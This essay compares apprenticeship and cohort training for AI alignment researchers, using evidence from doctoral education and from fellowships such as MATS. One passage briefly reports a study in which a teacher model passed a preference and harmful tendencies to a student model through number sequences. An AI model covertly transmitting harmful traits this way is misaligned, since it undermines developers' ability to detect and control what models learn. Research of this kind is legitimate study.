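# Training alignment researchers by apprenticeship or in cohorts

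## How researchers are trained, and what is being compared

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and how to detect when they do not. Researchers run experiments on language models, try to understand how those models work internally, design ways to supervise systems whose output people cannot easily check, and work on the mathematics of idealised agents.

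People learn alignment research in one of two ways, both of which universities used long before the field existed. In an apprenticeship, one senior researcher is mainly responsible for a trainee, who learns by working on that researcher's problems. In a cohort programme, trainees start together and share a timetable, teaching and usually several supervisors. Doctorates take both forms, and most of the evidence on which works better comes from doctoral students.

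### Two kinds of doctorate

The traditional doctorate in much of Europe is an apprenticeship. A student approaches a professor, who agrees to take the student on, often because a grant pays for work on a particular problem. Most of the topic is therefore settled before the student starts. The student spends the first year reading, learning the group's methods and extending something the professor already knows to be workable. In the second and third years the student runs the project and brings results to the professor, who is the main and sometimes the only source of feedback. The student then writes the thesis, and the professor decides when there is enough to submit. A formal examination follows, but few students reach it without the professor's consent. *How effective are doctoral schools?* (Baschung, 2020) quotes the sociologist Burton Clark's description of such students as "junior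 academic staff cut free from organized instruction" in an account of how European universities came to want a different model.

In a cohort doctorate, the university admits perhaps ten or fifteen students at once. In their first year they take the same courses and, in many programmes, do short projects with two or three different supervisors, so that each student sees several topics and supervisors before choosing a topic and a main supervisor. From the second year they do research much as an apprentice would, except that a second supervisor or a panel also reads their work, and the group keeps meeting to criticise one another's drafts. In the final year a committee, rather than one professor, tells each student whether the thesis is ready. The American graduate school, where students pass courses and examinations in a department before doing research there, is a related model that is older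 and larger. Britain's Centres for Doctoral Training are a more recent version of the cohort model.

Most programmes mix apprenticeship with cohort training. Swiss reports in 1997 said that doctoral students had too little supervision and too much teaching to do, and recommended doctoral schools as the remedy. Baschung explains that these schools added to the apprenticeship, and each student kept a department and a formal supervisor. A small majority of those who finished a Swiss doctorate in 2014 had the chance to join a school. The schools varied in what they offered. About 84% ran courses and seminars, 57% ran research colloquia in the student's own discipline, and 32% taught research management. Programmes that start with cohort training can also include an apprenticeship. An American student who has passed the departmental examinations, for example, may then spend four years in one professor's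 laboratory.

A study of students inside and outside a Swiss-style doctoral school compares apprenticeship plus some courses with apprenticeship alone. It can show whether the courses help, but it provides little evidence about what happens when several people share the supervisor's job. It is safer to judge a programme by who chooses the topic, who gives feedback and who decides that the work is done than by its label.

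### Routes into alignment research

A newcomer in 2026 has roughly six routes into the field. They differ in length and in how much time they offer with a mentor, meaning an experienced researcher who sets or approves a trainee's research direction and judges the work. *Programs Directory*, a personal guide for applicants by vivekstills, describes the formats of the first three examples below. MATS and OpenAI publish descriptions of their own programs.

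| Route | Example | Length | Contact with a mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading course | BlueDot Impact (online) | A few hours to eight weeks or more | None; a facilitator may lead discussion |
| Technical bootcamp | ARENA (London) | About five weeks | Teaching staff, no research mentor |
| Part-time remote project | SPAR | Some months, alongside work or study | Regular calls about one project |
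| Full-time fellowship | MATS (Berkeley and London) | About three months | One mentor or a small team, plus support staff |
| Fellowship in an AI company | OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Just under five months | Company researchers |
| Doctorate | Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI (London) | Three to six years | A supervisor throughout |

Reading courses and bootcamps teach material that someone has already worked out. Research training begins with part-time projects, such as those in SPAR. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025), one applicant's record of a season of applications, describes SPAR as online and unpaid, with applicants choosing among projects that mentors have posted. At MATS, people apply to a mentor's "stream" instead, and either propose a project while applying or agree on one with the mentor afterwards. MATS's *Summer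 2025* page compares this to applying to PhD supervisors. The comparison is fair, since each fellow is apprenticed to a mentor, within a cohort that shares offices, seminars and a start date. "Fellow" is the usual word for a trainee in a full-time programme of this kind, which lasts months and gives no degree. Fellows also get a research manager, a staff member who helps them plan and keep to schedule but does not set the direction of the research. The standard term is twelve weeks, though the *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* announcement gives ten, as part of a move to three cohorts a year.

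Company fellowships run somewhat longer and place fellows alongside the firm's own researchers. OpenAI's pilot runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Anthropic has a similar programme of about four months. In one project there, for example, fellows had a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a "student" model on them. The student acquired the preference, though only when both models started from the same base model, and harmful tendencies were transmitted in the same way. Nearly all these programmes are for people early in a research career or new to the field. One exception is a paid Anthropic residency of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders, listed among recent additions in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026).

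People take these routes in different orders. Johannes Treutlein went from MATS to a doctorate at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley and then to Anthropic. Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, did a doctorate in machine learning before becoming a fellow. The *Our Winter 2026 Fellows* page of ERA, another full-time fellowship, includes a student about to finish at the London doctoral centre listed in the table. So doctorates and fellowships are only partly alternatives, and some of what a three-month fellowship appears to produce comes from the four or five years of doctoral study before it.

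The programmes can still be roughly ranked. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a forum post updated in September 2026, sorts them by how ready an applicant should be. It puts MATS and the company fellowships in the top tier, SPAR and ARENA one below, and introductory courses below that. The post calls these placements "somewhat vibes based", and one commenter thought it "wild" to put SPAR in the same category as ERA. The broad pattern is probably right. It makes the programmes hard to compare, because those that give the most time with well-known mentors also take the strongest applicants.

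### How many people

*AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* (Topaz, agucova and Bates, 2026), a post of 13 April, gives a forecast of 2,000 to 2,500 fellows for 2026. Topaz, agucova and Bates counted more than 20 research fellowships, both technical and policy. For the post as a whole, they cite two years of running talent programmes, their own hiring, and conversations with about 30 senior leaders. They are well placed to make the forecast, but it is not a count of people who finished a fellowship. Żurek (2026) repeated the range a few weeks later in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, and Thomas-Walters (2026) credited it to Żurek in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, so the three sources share a single estimate.

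If the forecast is roughly right, growth is rapid. MATS, one of the best-known programmes, has taken 631 people since late 2021, and the forecast for this year alone is three to four times that. Żurek's best guess is that several hundred people also finish governance fellowships each year. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts the whole non-technical workforce, across 45 organisations, at 489 full-time equivalents, so one year's policy fellows would be about as numerous as that workforce. Some fellows presumably go into government or other work outside those organisations, and some leave the field. Others are counted twice, because people often take one fellowship after another.

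Żurek also reports that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, based on research that was unpublished at the time. MATS was less selective than that in 2025. *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, by a member of its staff, gives acceptance rates of 33% for summer 2022 and 4.3% for summer 2025. The 2025 rate rises to about 7% if people who never completed the application are excluded, so rates from different programmes are hard to compare unless each programme states whom it counted. The application is long; yeedrag spent 22 hours on it, including tests. Even at 7%, fellows are a small and unusual minority of the people who want to do this work. Mentors are also scarce, and Żurek thinks the field now has a greater shortage of senior researchers than of beginners.

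### What counts as success

Four outcomes matter for the comparison, and a training structure can be good at one and bad at another.

Completion means finishing the degree or programme one entered. It is the easiest measure to count, and it is most informative for doctorates, because students have years in which to drop out, while a twelve-week fellowship leaves little time to do so.

Research independence is the ability to choose, carry out and defend a line of research without a mentor's direction. Publications are a poor measure of it, since a student can publish several good papers on a supervisor's ideas. Developing independence can also conflict with completion, because a supervisor who assigns a safe, well-defined problem makes the student more likely to finish but deprives them of practice in finding one.

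Research taste is judgement about which problems, methods and results are worth pursuing, exercised before the outcome is known. The timing matters because almost anyone can admire a result once it has succeeded. Taste also differs from independence, since many independent researchers confidently choose bad problems.

Field growth is the research capacity that training adds to the field beyond what it would have had anyway. It depends on retention, meaning whether people still work in the field some years later, and on whether some of them go on to train others. Programmes usually report the share of alumni with relevant jobs, which is a different quantity. Thomas-Walters counts a placement as growth only if the person would not otherwise have got there and nobody equally good would otherwise have filled the job. That seems slightly too strict. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied to Thomas-Walters's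 post that the programme mainly aims to speed people into safety careers, not to be the sole cause of their getting there. Someone who arrives in 2026 instead of 2028 adds two years of work, and anyone who expects the decisive period to be short will value those years highly. Field growth is therefore better counted in years of research than in numbers of people. Either way, measuring it requires estimating what would have happened without the programme.

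### Three ways to misread the results

A selection effect is a difference between groups that comes from who entered them rather than from what was done to them. Suppose a fellowship ranks its applicants and admits the top 20. Two years later, 16 of them work in alignment, and the fellowship advertises a success rate of 80%. But of the next 20 applicants, whom the fellowship turned away, 14 also work in alignment. This comparison suggests that the programme added two people to the field, and perhaps fewer, since the admitted applicants were ranked higher from the start.

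Programmes could check this with records they already hold, but Thomas-Walters audited 17 AI safety talent programmes and found none with a published comparison group. She proposes a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above an admission cut-off with people just below it, reasoning that the order of applicants so close to the line is nearly arbitrary. Most cohorts are too small for this (LASR Labs, a London programme, takes 12 to 16 people), so several programmes would have to pool their data. Studies of doctoral training have a similar problem, because cohort doctorates often come with generous funding and competitive entry, either of which could raise completion on its own.

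Right-censoring occurs when a study ends before some people have finished, so their outcomes are unknown. Suppose ten students start a doctorate in 2020 and the study closes in 2025, when four have graduated, one has quit and five are still writing. Counting the five as failures gives a completion rate of 40%. Leaving them out gives four out of five, or 80%. The true rate could end up anywhere from 40% to 90%. These errors matter most when researchers compare a new cohort programme with an old apprenticeship whose slow students have had time to finish. The usual fix is to compare both groups at the same number of years after entry. Alignment fellowships are so new that it is too early to know whether nearly all of their participants will become senior researchers.

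Survivorship bias is the error of judging a training method only by those who stayed. Suppose a professor who almost never meets students takes on twelve over a career. Three become professors and say that being left alone taught them to think. The other nine leave research, and nobody asks them. Someone who heard only from the three would conclude that neglect trains scientists well. The alumni statements on the MATS website could mislead in the same way, since most come from people now working at places such as Anthropic, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute. Their accounts may well be accurate, but a fellow who found the twelve weeks useless and went back to an old job is unlikely to be quoted there.

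## The case for learning from one senior researcher

The main argument for apprenticeship is that researchers know a good deal that they cannot write down. Students can learn methods and results from textbooks and papers, but these do not help much with deciding whether an odd measurement is a discovery or an equipment fault, how long to persist with an experiment that keeps failing, or which of ten workable projects deserves the next year. Good researchers make such decisions well, often without being able to explain how. To learn this, a newcomer has to work beside one of them for a long time, watching them make decisions and trying some under correction. Classmates cannot replace the senior researcher because they have not learned to make these decisions either.

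Many eminent scientists believe in learning from one senior researcher. In a Web of Stories interview, one of them compared research to a medieval craft, which people learn from a master and not from books. The scientist could not say exactly what the craft consisted of, but advised young people to choose their mentors well.

### Tacit knowledge

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, called this kind of skill tacit knowledge. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), by the sociologist Harry Collins, credits Polanyi with introducing the idea that scientists have tacit knowledge.

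Polanyi's best-known example is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to the right steers to the right, and the resulting curve pushes them upright again. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he gave the rule that, for a given angle of imbalance, the sharpness of the curve must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so a cyclist going twice as fast needs a curve only a quarter as sharp. Almost no cyclist knows this rule, though all of them follow it, and learning it does not help anyone to ride.

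Polanyi thought that much of science was like this. He argued that an apprentice who watches and imitates a master can pick up rules that the master follows without knowing it. Apprentices have to begin by trusting the master, because they can't check reasons that nobody has stated. And if a whole generation stops practising a skill, it is lost, even if the books about it survive.

Mental work relies on tacit knowledge as well as manual work does. Collins uses school algebra as an example. A pupil may remember which teacher explained how to solve equations, and even in which week, but no pupil can say who taught them that the symbol *x* means the same thing in chalk as in ink, can stand for any number, and must keep one value throughout a problem.

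### The laboratories that tried to build a laser

Collins studied tacit knowledge in a case where success was easy to recognise. Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser that ran at atmospheric pressure, when nobody else had got much beyond half that pressure. Physicists called it the TEA laser, for "transversely excited atmospheric". Its inventors sent a very short electrical pulse across the gas instead of along it, so the current spread evenly and had no time to form a spark. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

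Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, then traced the help they had received back to laboratories in North America. Although much had already been written about the device, nobody he spoke to had built one from written sources alone, even with access to unpublished reports, and several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all learned from one that already had a working laser. Their members visited it, went home, often failed, and then telephoned or visited again. Intermediaries were useful only if they had built a laser themselves. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from someone who had all the particulars but had never built one, and both failed.

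In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins described one of the details that the written instructions left out. Someone who had visited a working laser would build a metal frame to hold a large, heavy capacitor close to the top electrode. Someone with only the circuit diagram, which does not show where to mount the capacitor, would naturally put it on the bench. The wire to the electrode was then too long, which gave it too much inductance (opposition to rapid changes in current), and the laser did not work.

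Often the experts did not know what mattered either. One source laboratory passed on a set of equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A British laboratory that took this seriously found the electrodes impossible to make, and by Collins's estimate wasted perhaps six months and £2,000. Another British group had filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both of their lasers worked perfectly well.

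Only part of this was tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense, because some scientists were deliberately keeping things back. One told Collins that a published article always contains enough to prove that its authors succeeded, but never enough for anyone else to repeat the work. Others answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Even details left out unintentionally could go into a manual once somebody noticed they were missing. A later article gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, though the American group that set out to follow it began by telephoning its authors. Personal contact therefore seems to matter most while a field is young and nobody has sorted the important details from the rest. Collins warned that his case was untypical for this reason. Alignment research is young too, so the argument probably applies to it more strongly than to an established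 subject.

However, the laser builders did not need a long apprenticeship. Only four of the twelve links through which the technique spread involved someone moving to another laboratory for an extended period. Visits and telephone calls were enough for the other eight. These were experienced physicists learning to build one device, and a beginner learning to do research presumably needs much longer. The knowledge also need not come from one person. Taber (2013), reviewing a later book by Collins, explains that Collins came to see an important kind of tacit knowledge as belonging to a community, and that people acquire it by taking part in that community. A newcomer could do that in a good research group without a single master.

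Some skills spread more slowly. Russian physicists measured how well sapphire keeps vibrating after a disturbance, and no one in the West repeated their results until the summer of 1999, about twenty years later. Collins attributes at least some of the delay to tacit knowledge. The title of his paper also mentions trust, and Western physicists who doubted the Russian figures would have had less reason to go and learn the method.

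### What Nobel laureates learned from their masters

The laser study concerns technique. The classic evidence on whether apprenticeship passes on judgement comes from the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman, who interviewed 41 of the 56 Nobel laureates then living in the United States for her book *Scientific Elite*. Robert Merton drew on these interviews in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968). He reports that the laureates put less weight on the techniques and theories they had learned from their masters than on norms and values. Almost all stressed finding problems as well as solving them. They typically said they had acquired their sense of which problems were significant, an important part of research taste, while training in a stimulating laboratory. One recalled a chemist who had steered him towards important questions and away from endless detail. Another learned in a European laboratory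 that an unimportant experiment is at least as hard to do as an important one.

Merton also gives an example of how a master can change a scientist's standards. The biologist Seymour Benzer was publishing a great deal when Max Delbrück, a physicist turned biologist, wrote to Benzer's wife that her husband should stop writing so many papers. Benzer stopped, and later said that Delbrück had saved him. A handbook could contain the same advice, but Delbrück could see that it applied to Benzer at that moment, and he had the standing to make Benzer listen.

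Of 55 American laureates, 34 had worked as young scientists under at least one laureate, and between them they had worked under 46 laureates. Zuckerman's later count, over a longer period, was 48 out of 92. Both shares are more than half, far higher than anyone would expect if young scientists chose their supervisors at random.

Zuckerman described a process of mutual selection, in which masters look for gifted apprentices and gifted apprentices look for masters. Bukodi and colleagues (2024), in *Social stratification in science*, found the same process in two case studies at Cambridge. Merton notes that six universities awarded 22% of American doctorates in the physical and biological sciences but trained 69% of the doctoral graduates who later won a Nobel Prize, and that these universities' prestige drew a disproportionate share of the most promising students. Past laureates can also nominate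 candidates for the prize, which gives their former students a well-placed advocate.

The interviews also suffer from survivorship bias, since some of the masters' other apprentices may have heard the same advice about important problems and spent ten years failing to solve one. The laureates' accounts are good evidence of what they learned, but they cannot establish how much difference it made.

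### Testing whether the teacher makes the difference

Separating the effect of teaching from that of selection would require taking good professors away from some students but not others, for reasons unrelated to the students. The Nazi government did this in 1933, when it passed a law expelling Jewish and "politically unreliable" civil servants. The law covered most university professors because they were civil servants. In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) used the dismissals as a natural experiment, meaning an event outside researchers' control that changes conditions for one group but not for a comparable group.

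By the end of 1934 German universities had lost 41 of their 224 mathematicians with the right to teach, and these 41 had produced nearly half of the field's output, weighted by citations. Göttingen lost ten of its seventeen mathematicians and Berlin five of thirteen, while fifteen of the 33 departments lost nobody. When the Nazi education minister asked David Hilbert how mathematics was faring at Göttingen without its Jewish members, he replied, "There is really none any more." Most of those dismissed soon emigrated and could hardly go on supervising from abroad. Replacements took years, partly because the states did not want to pay a successor's salary on top of the dismissed professor's pension.

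Waldinger's data cover all 690 people who received a doctorate in mathematics from a German university between 1923 and 1938. He scored each professor by the citations to their papers from 1925 to 1932, and each department by the average of its professors' scores. He then compared the change in students' results in departments where the dismissals altered this average with the change elsewhere over the same years. This removes the effects of permanent differences between departments, such as Göttingen's ability to attract better students, and of anything that affected every department alike, including Nazi policy towards students in general. The comparison works only if results in both groups of departments would have moved in parallel without the dismissals.

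The effects he found are large. A rise of one standard deviation is roughly the difference between an average department and a clearly strong one.

| Outcome for the student | Average across all 690 | Effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in faculty quality |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24.1% | +13 percentage points |
| Later became a full professor | 18.7% | +10 percentage points |
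| Received any citations over a career | 29.9% | +16 percentage points |
| Number of citations over a career | 11.2 | +6.3 |

Each effect is more than half the average for that outcome, and two of them cover whole careers, some of which lasted into the 1980s. This is much better evidence than the laureates' recollections for the claim that the people around a student during training matter.

Waldinger's study is weaker evidence for apprenticeship in particular, because it measured the quality of departments, not of individual supervisors. A student at Göttingen in 1934 may have lost an adviser, but had also lost lecturers, seminars and people to write references. Some findings point towards the supervisor. According to Times Higher Education, the dismissals did most harm to students of highly cited professors, and Waldinger ruled out the simpler explanation that each remaining professor had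 too many students. In a companion paper, *Peer Effects in Science*, he found that the quality of local colleagues was very important for doctoral students but made no difference to the output of established professors. That fits the idea that young researchers learn something from their seniors that older ones already know. Waldinger's own explanation is that doctoral students do not yet have a professional network outside their university, which would mean that part of what they lost was introductions to other researchers rather than training in how to do research.

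*Fast Track or Failure* (Van Ours and Ridder, 2000) seems to contradict the previous study. It followed doctoral students in economics at three Dutch universities and found that students whose supervisors published more were more likely to finish and less likely to drop out. But this seemed to be because productive supervisors attracted and selected better students. The study found no evidence that having an active researcher as a supervisor made a difference by itself.

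Both results can be true, because they concern different outcomes. Van Ours and Ridder studied which students finished. Waldinger's records cover only students who finished, so he could see the quality of their work and their later careers, but not who gave up. A strong supervisor may greatly improve a thesis without doing much for the student's chances of completing it. The studies also made different comparisons. A Dutch student with an unproductive supervisor could still talk to productive economists in the same department, whereas at Göttingen most of the department had gone. The Dutch study may also have been too small to detect a modest effect.

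Selection and teaching can also both contribute to students' success. In Waldinger's data, 25.0% of students from the ten strongest departments became full professors, compared with 12.1% from the other departments. Some of that gap reflects differences that existed before training began, because outstanding students often moved to Göttingen or Berlin to study under the leading mathematicians. The dismissals of professors show that the training itself probably accounts for some of it too.

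### A small stream of alignment fellows

Alex Turner and Alex Cloud run Team Shard, a MATS stream that is about as close to an apprenticeship as a fellowship of a few months can be. *Apply for Alignment Mentorship from TurnTrout and Alex Cloud* describes the stream to applicants for summer 2026. Each mentor meets each fellow alone for about 45 minutes a week, and the whole team has lunch together once a week. Turner and Cloud contrast this with a weekly half-hour call to a remote mentor. In summer 2025 the fellows also lifted weights together twice a week.

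Former fellows say they gained something close to what the laureates described to Zuckerman. One learned to form independent opinions about alignment, turn them into concrete hypotheses and test them. Another learned how to "make progress when everyone in the room is uncertain". A third says Turner encouraged people to take their own ideas seriously. No fellow mentions a programming technique in the testimonials, although the stream has produced several technical methods, including early work on steering vectors, which researchers add to a language model's internal activity to change its behavior.

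Several former fellows have done well. Lisa Thiergart became a research lead at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment organisation, and Jacob Goldman-Wetzler and Cloud both received offers from Anthropic. Cloud went from fellow in one MATS round to co-mentor in the next in under a year, and was later the lead author of the paper on the teacher model with a preference for owls.

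This is a recruiting post, and it lists the successes without giving the total number of fellows. Turner and Cloud also choose from strong applicants, so the Dutch finding about productive supervisors may well apply to them. The apprenticeship is also short, whereas Polanyi had years in mind. Two 45-minute meetings a week come to about 18 hours over a twelve-week term, plus lunches and whatever the mentors write in between. If fellows do acquire judgement in that time, either some of it can be passed on faster than Polanyi supposed or they arrive with much of it already.

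### Relying on one person, and on few of them

An apprentice depends heavily on one person remaining available. The mathematicians of 1933 are an extreme case, but supervisors also fall ill, change jobs or lose interest, and an apprentice without a second supervisor then has nobody who knows the work. An apprentice can also pick up the master's mistakes. Polanyi's apprentice has to trust before understanding, and so cannot tell a sound habit from a superstition. The laboratory that struggled to machine its electrodes had learned its false belief about precision, like everything else, from the experts.

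Close supervision can also leave trainees doubting their own ability. The chemistry laureate Robert Lefkowitz argues in Coaching for Leaders' *Robert Lefkowitz, A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to Stockholm* that micromanaged trainees may make good progress but never gain the confidence of knowing that the success was theirs. Employers may also doubt the trainees' ability. One laureate quoted by Merton said that publishing only alongside famous names counts against a young scientist, because nobody can tell who contributed what. The disadvantage fades if the scientist later does good work alone, but it comes when they are looking for a first job.

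The larger difficulty is that few people can learn this way. One of the TEA laser's inventors told Collins that requests to lecture and attend conferences had halted his development programme for a year, during which he travelled 86,000 miles. The British laboratory that helped most of the others became harder to reach as enquiries piled up. Only people who had built the laser could teach others to build it, so an intermediary could not take over the work. If research judgement spreads in the same way, a programme cannot add teachers by hiring capable staff who have never done research. It has to wait until its apprentices are able to teach, and each teacher can take only a handful of apprentices at a time.

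According to Times Higher Education, Waldinger concluded from the dismissals that policymakers should put large doctoral programmes in a small number of very good universities, where many students can learn from the same strong researchers. He did not conclude that every student needs a professor to themselves.

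## The case for training in cohorts

Supporters of cohort training can accept everything Polanyi wrote about tacit knowledge, but they dispute that it all has to come from one person. A beginner needs many kinds of help, and only some of them require a senior researcher. Fellow trainees can often explain the basics better than an expert can, and a second supervisor may catch the first one's mistakes. Trainees who join a programme instead of working under one professor can also put off choosing a topic until they know enough to choose well. And if the group takes over the routine teaching, the few senior people in a field can keep their time for judgements that nobody else can make.

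### What trainees learn from one another

Experts tend to forget what they once found hard, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge. Suppose a new fellow trains a language model on recorded conversations and it produces nonsense because the fellow left out the markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. The mentor has added those markers for years without thinking about it, and so never mentioned them. Another fellow who lost two days to the same mistake last month will ask about the markers first. That fellow also sits at the next desk, and most people find it easier to ask a peer a question that might be stupid.

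The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Why study at SWC?* describes a neuroscience doctorate at University College London (UCL) that teaches students in cohorts. New students learn the subject's underlying ideas by building an increasingly sophisticated robot, on the principle that there should be no "black boxes". Second-year students teach the first-years, and because they were beginners a year earlier, they can remember which steps confused them. Students also take a practical course together in experimental design, electrophysiology (measuring the electrical activity of nerve cells), optics and data analysis.

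Students elsewhere want more contact of this sort. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC, 2021), the largest single funder of British doctorates in those subjects, held focus groups when it reviewed its support for students. The students valued hearing about one another's experiences, and one of their main requests was for more activities with other students. *Beyond the thesis* (Fawcett, 2026) reports a survey of 35 doctoral students on programmes funded by the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity. Training designed for the whole cohort and technical training stood out as useful and important, and students ranked technical training as the most helpful. The survey was small and covered only students who already had a cohort, so it is evidence that they liked the arrangement, but not that they learned more from it.

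Peers can also become colleagues. Marius Hobbhahn, quoted in MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, believes that Apollo Research "almost certainly would not have happened" without MATS. Founders need to know and trust one another, and fellows can watch each other work for weeks without committing to anything. An apprentice working alone with a professor is less likely to meet a future co-founder.

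Peer teaching probably works best for things someone in the group already knows. A group of beginners can agree on a bad research question as easily as on a good one, and none of them has the experience to notice.

### Several supervisors

A second adviser could have helped the British laser builders who struggled to machine their electrodes precisely. The group that had filed its electrodes roughly could have told them that such precision was unnecessary. Similarly, a trainee whose two supervisors succeed at the same job in different ways can see that neither way is essential.

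EPSRC found that students benefited from having more supervisors only when each supervisor had a clear role and accepted the arrangement. The most common comment about supervision was that students struggled to balance the demands of different people, particularly academic and industrial supervisors, and had to work out how to do so themselves.

MATS's *Summer 2026* page describes a "megastream" in which mentors from several organisations share an application process and often advise on projects together. Each project has a primary mentor, who makes the main decisions and is the first person fellows go to. Co-mentors come to meetings as needed and comment on the work. Fellows therefore get a second opinion but know who decides if the mentors disagree.

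### Choosing a topic later

Applicants for a traditional doctorate have to choose a supervisor based on published papers, a conversation or two and perhaps what current students tell them. According to a British Neuroscience Association notice for the 2018 intake, students at the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre take a semester of courses, work in three laboratories in turn, and then choose a project and an adviser at the start of the second year. By then they know whether the head of each laboratory has time for students and whether the daily work suits them. They can also leave a laboratory without abandoning a thesis.

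The megastream does something similar in a week. Anthropic opens the programme with a session in which dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organisations pitch projects. Fellows have about a week to try some of them before submitting their preferences, and they start on a project in the second week. A week is long enough to discover that a dataset is useless or an experiment too expensive, but probably not to learn whether the question is worth answering. Choosing late also takes time away from research, about a twelfth of the fellowship and a quarter of the four-year doctorate.

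### Sharing senior researchers' time

Giving a lecture takes the same time whether one student attends or ten. Staff at the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre and at Gatsby, a partner doctoral programme, take turns lecturing so that one course serves the students of both.

Mentors can also meet fellows as a group. Arthur Conmy, a MATS mentor, schedules an hour a week with all his fellows together and often adds individual meetings to see how they are doing. Abram Demski, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, offers each fellow an hour alone and also holds a two-hour group meeting. With four fellows, Conmy's scheduled meetings would take one hour a week and Demski's would take six. Each of Conmy's four would get only about fifteen minutes on their own project, but would also hear him discuss the other three projects. Supporters of apprenticeship believe people acquire taste by watching someone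 make many decisions, and a group meeting lets each fellow see more decisions per hour of the mentor's time.

### Britain's Centres for Doctoral Training

The largest British experiment with cohorts is the Centre for Doctoral Training. EPSRC has funded such centres, under various names, since 1992. It set up about 50 in 2009, and in the 2018 round it supported 75 from its normal budget and another 16 in artificial intelligence. By its 2021 review, it was spending roughly £200 million a year on doctoral students, about 45% of it through these centres. A similar share went to Doctoral Training Partnerships, which give universities block funding by formula and leave the training largely to each student's supervisors.

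*EPSRC Centres for Doctoral Training*, a call for about 40 centres from UKRI, EPSRC's parent body, sets out how a centre should work. Each centre admits five yearly intakes averaging ten students, each on a four-year doctorate, and has a pool of around 20 to 40 supervisors. Students take assessed courses, and throughout the doctorate they learn from others in their own intake and in the years above and below. Each student does an original research project, which the supervisors must plan so that the student can submit a thesis within the four funded years. EPSRC pays for the equivalent of 40 of the 50 students, and the centre must raise money for the rest from universities, companies or other sources. A director runs the centre with a management team, and a mostly independent board advises them.

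Such a centre does little to help scarce supervisors train more students. Fifty students among 20 to 40 supervisors gives each supervisor between one and three students over the life of the grant, or a few more if every student has a second supervisor. The grant does not pay for supervision. Students share the teaching, the staff who organise it and each other's company. The British centres can therefore be used to test whether those things help, but they are weak evidence that one senior researcher can train more people.

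Centres that train doctoral students in cohorts have been controversial because of their cost. Howgego and Jump (2012), in *Research intelligence*, quote an estimate by Adrian Sutton, who chaired a centre at Imperial College London, that cohort training costs 60% more than traditional models, so the money for ten cohort students would pay for sixteen apprentices. EPSRC stopped funding studentships attached to individual professors' projects, and expected to support 1,000 fewer students in 2011–12 than the year before. In its 2021 review, however, EPSRC found that each funding route's share of students closely matched its share of spending, which suggests that a centre student costs the council about as much per year as any other. Both figures could be right, because a fourth year by itself adds a third to the cost of a three-year doctorate, and outside partners pay part of the cost at the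 centres.

Some scientists objected to the training as well as the price. Tony Barrett, a chemist at Imperial, thought the centres would weaken the requirement for an original contribution to knowledge, and called the time spent on "soft skills" an "appalling waste of young scientists' talent". He also complained that professors could no longer recruit students for exploratory work outside the council's priorities. Alison Rodger, who directed a centre at Warwick, conceded that her students' interdisciplinary projects would "never have the depth" of a standard doctorate, but she was still "fanatically in favour" of the model for such projects because it created a community around them.

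EPSRC's 2021 review offers mixed evidence for training in cohorts. Three-quarters of all the students EPSRC funds submit a thesis, and students in its doctoral training centres are marginally less likely to do so than those in its doctoral training partnerships. EPSRC has heard anecdotally that some leave early because an industrial partner offers them a job. Between the 2010 and 2014 intakes, centre students began to submit sooner, while the time to submission on other routes stayed fairly stable. EPSRC suggests that this is because centres learned to design more manageable projects. The review reports graduates' jobs for all EPSRC students together, so it doesn't show whether those from centres had better careers.

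Students were happiest with their courses when they could choose what to take. Those with a fixed set of requirements found it restrictive and thought it kept them from more useful training. This is a drawback of the cohort model, since a cohort can only share a course if most of its members take it.

EPSRC also commissioned the research institute RAND Europe to search the literature. *EPSRC review of doctoral education* (Stevenson, d'Angelo and colleagues, 2021) found 4,455 studies in English from the previous decade and kept 114. Some discussed new approaches to doctoral training in engineering and the physical sciences, and suggested that group supervision might be a useful support. None analysed how the different approaches affected students' outcomes, although EPSRC had by then been paying for centres for almost thirty years.

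### A disputed set of ratings

Much of the debate over the centres' quality has relied on the council's own inspections. An independent mid-term review in 2012 found that most of the centres set up in 2009 were making good progress or better. In August 2017 EPSRC published a review of the next round, which had 115 centres and more than 7,000 students. EPSRC's chief executive, Philip Nelson, said the centres were "setting the gold standard for cohort-based doctoral training in the UK".

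An academic who wished to remain anonymous then asked for each centre's score under the Freedom of Information Act. UKRI rejected the request as "vexatious", but the Information Commissioner ordered it to release the scores. According to Times Higher Education's *UK research council 'misleading' on quality of doctoral training* (2018), only 44 of the 115 centres had received the top rating of "good". Another 19 were rated below "satisfactory" and had to attend further interviews. The council had allowed some of these centres to seek more funding. One academic who had just interviewed applicants for the next round had not known that the mid-term scores existed. She said she would not have passed a centre rated below satisfactory without an honest explanation. In its later call for centres, UKRI states that it will give reviewers only the information about existing centres that applicants provide.

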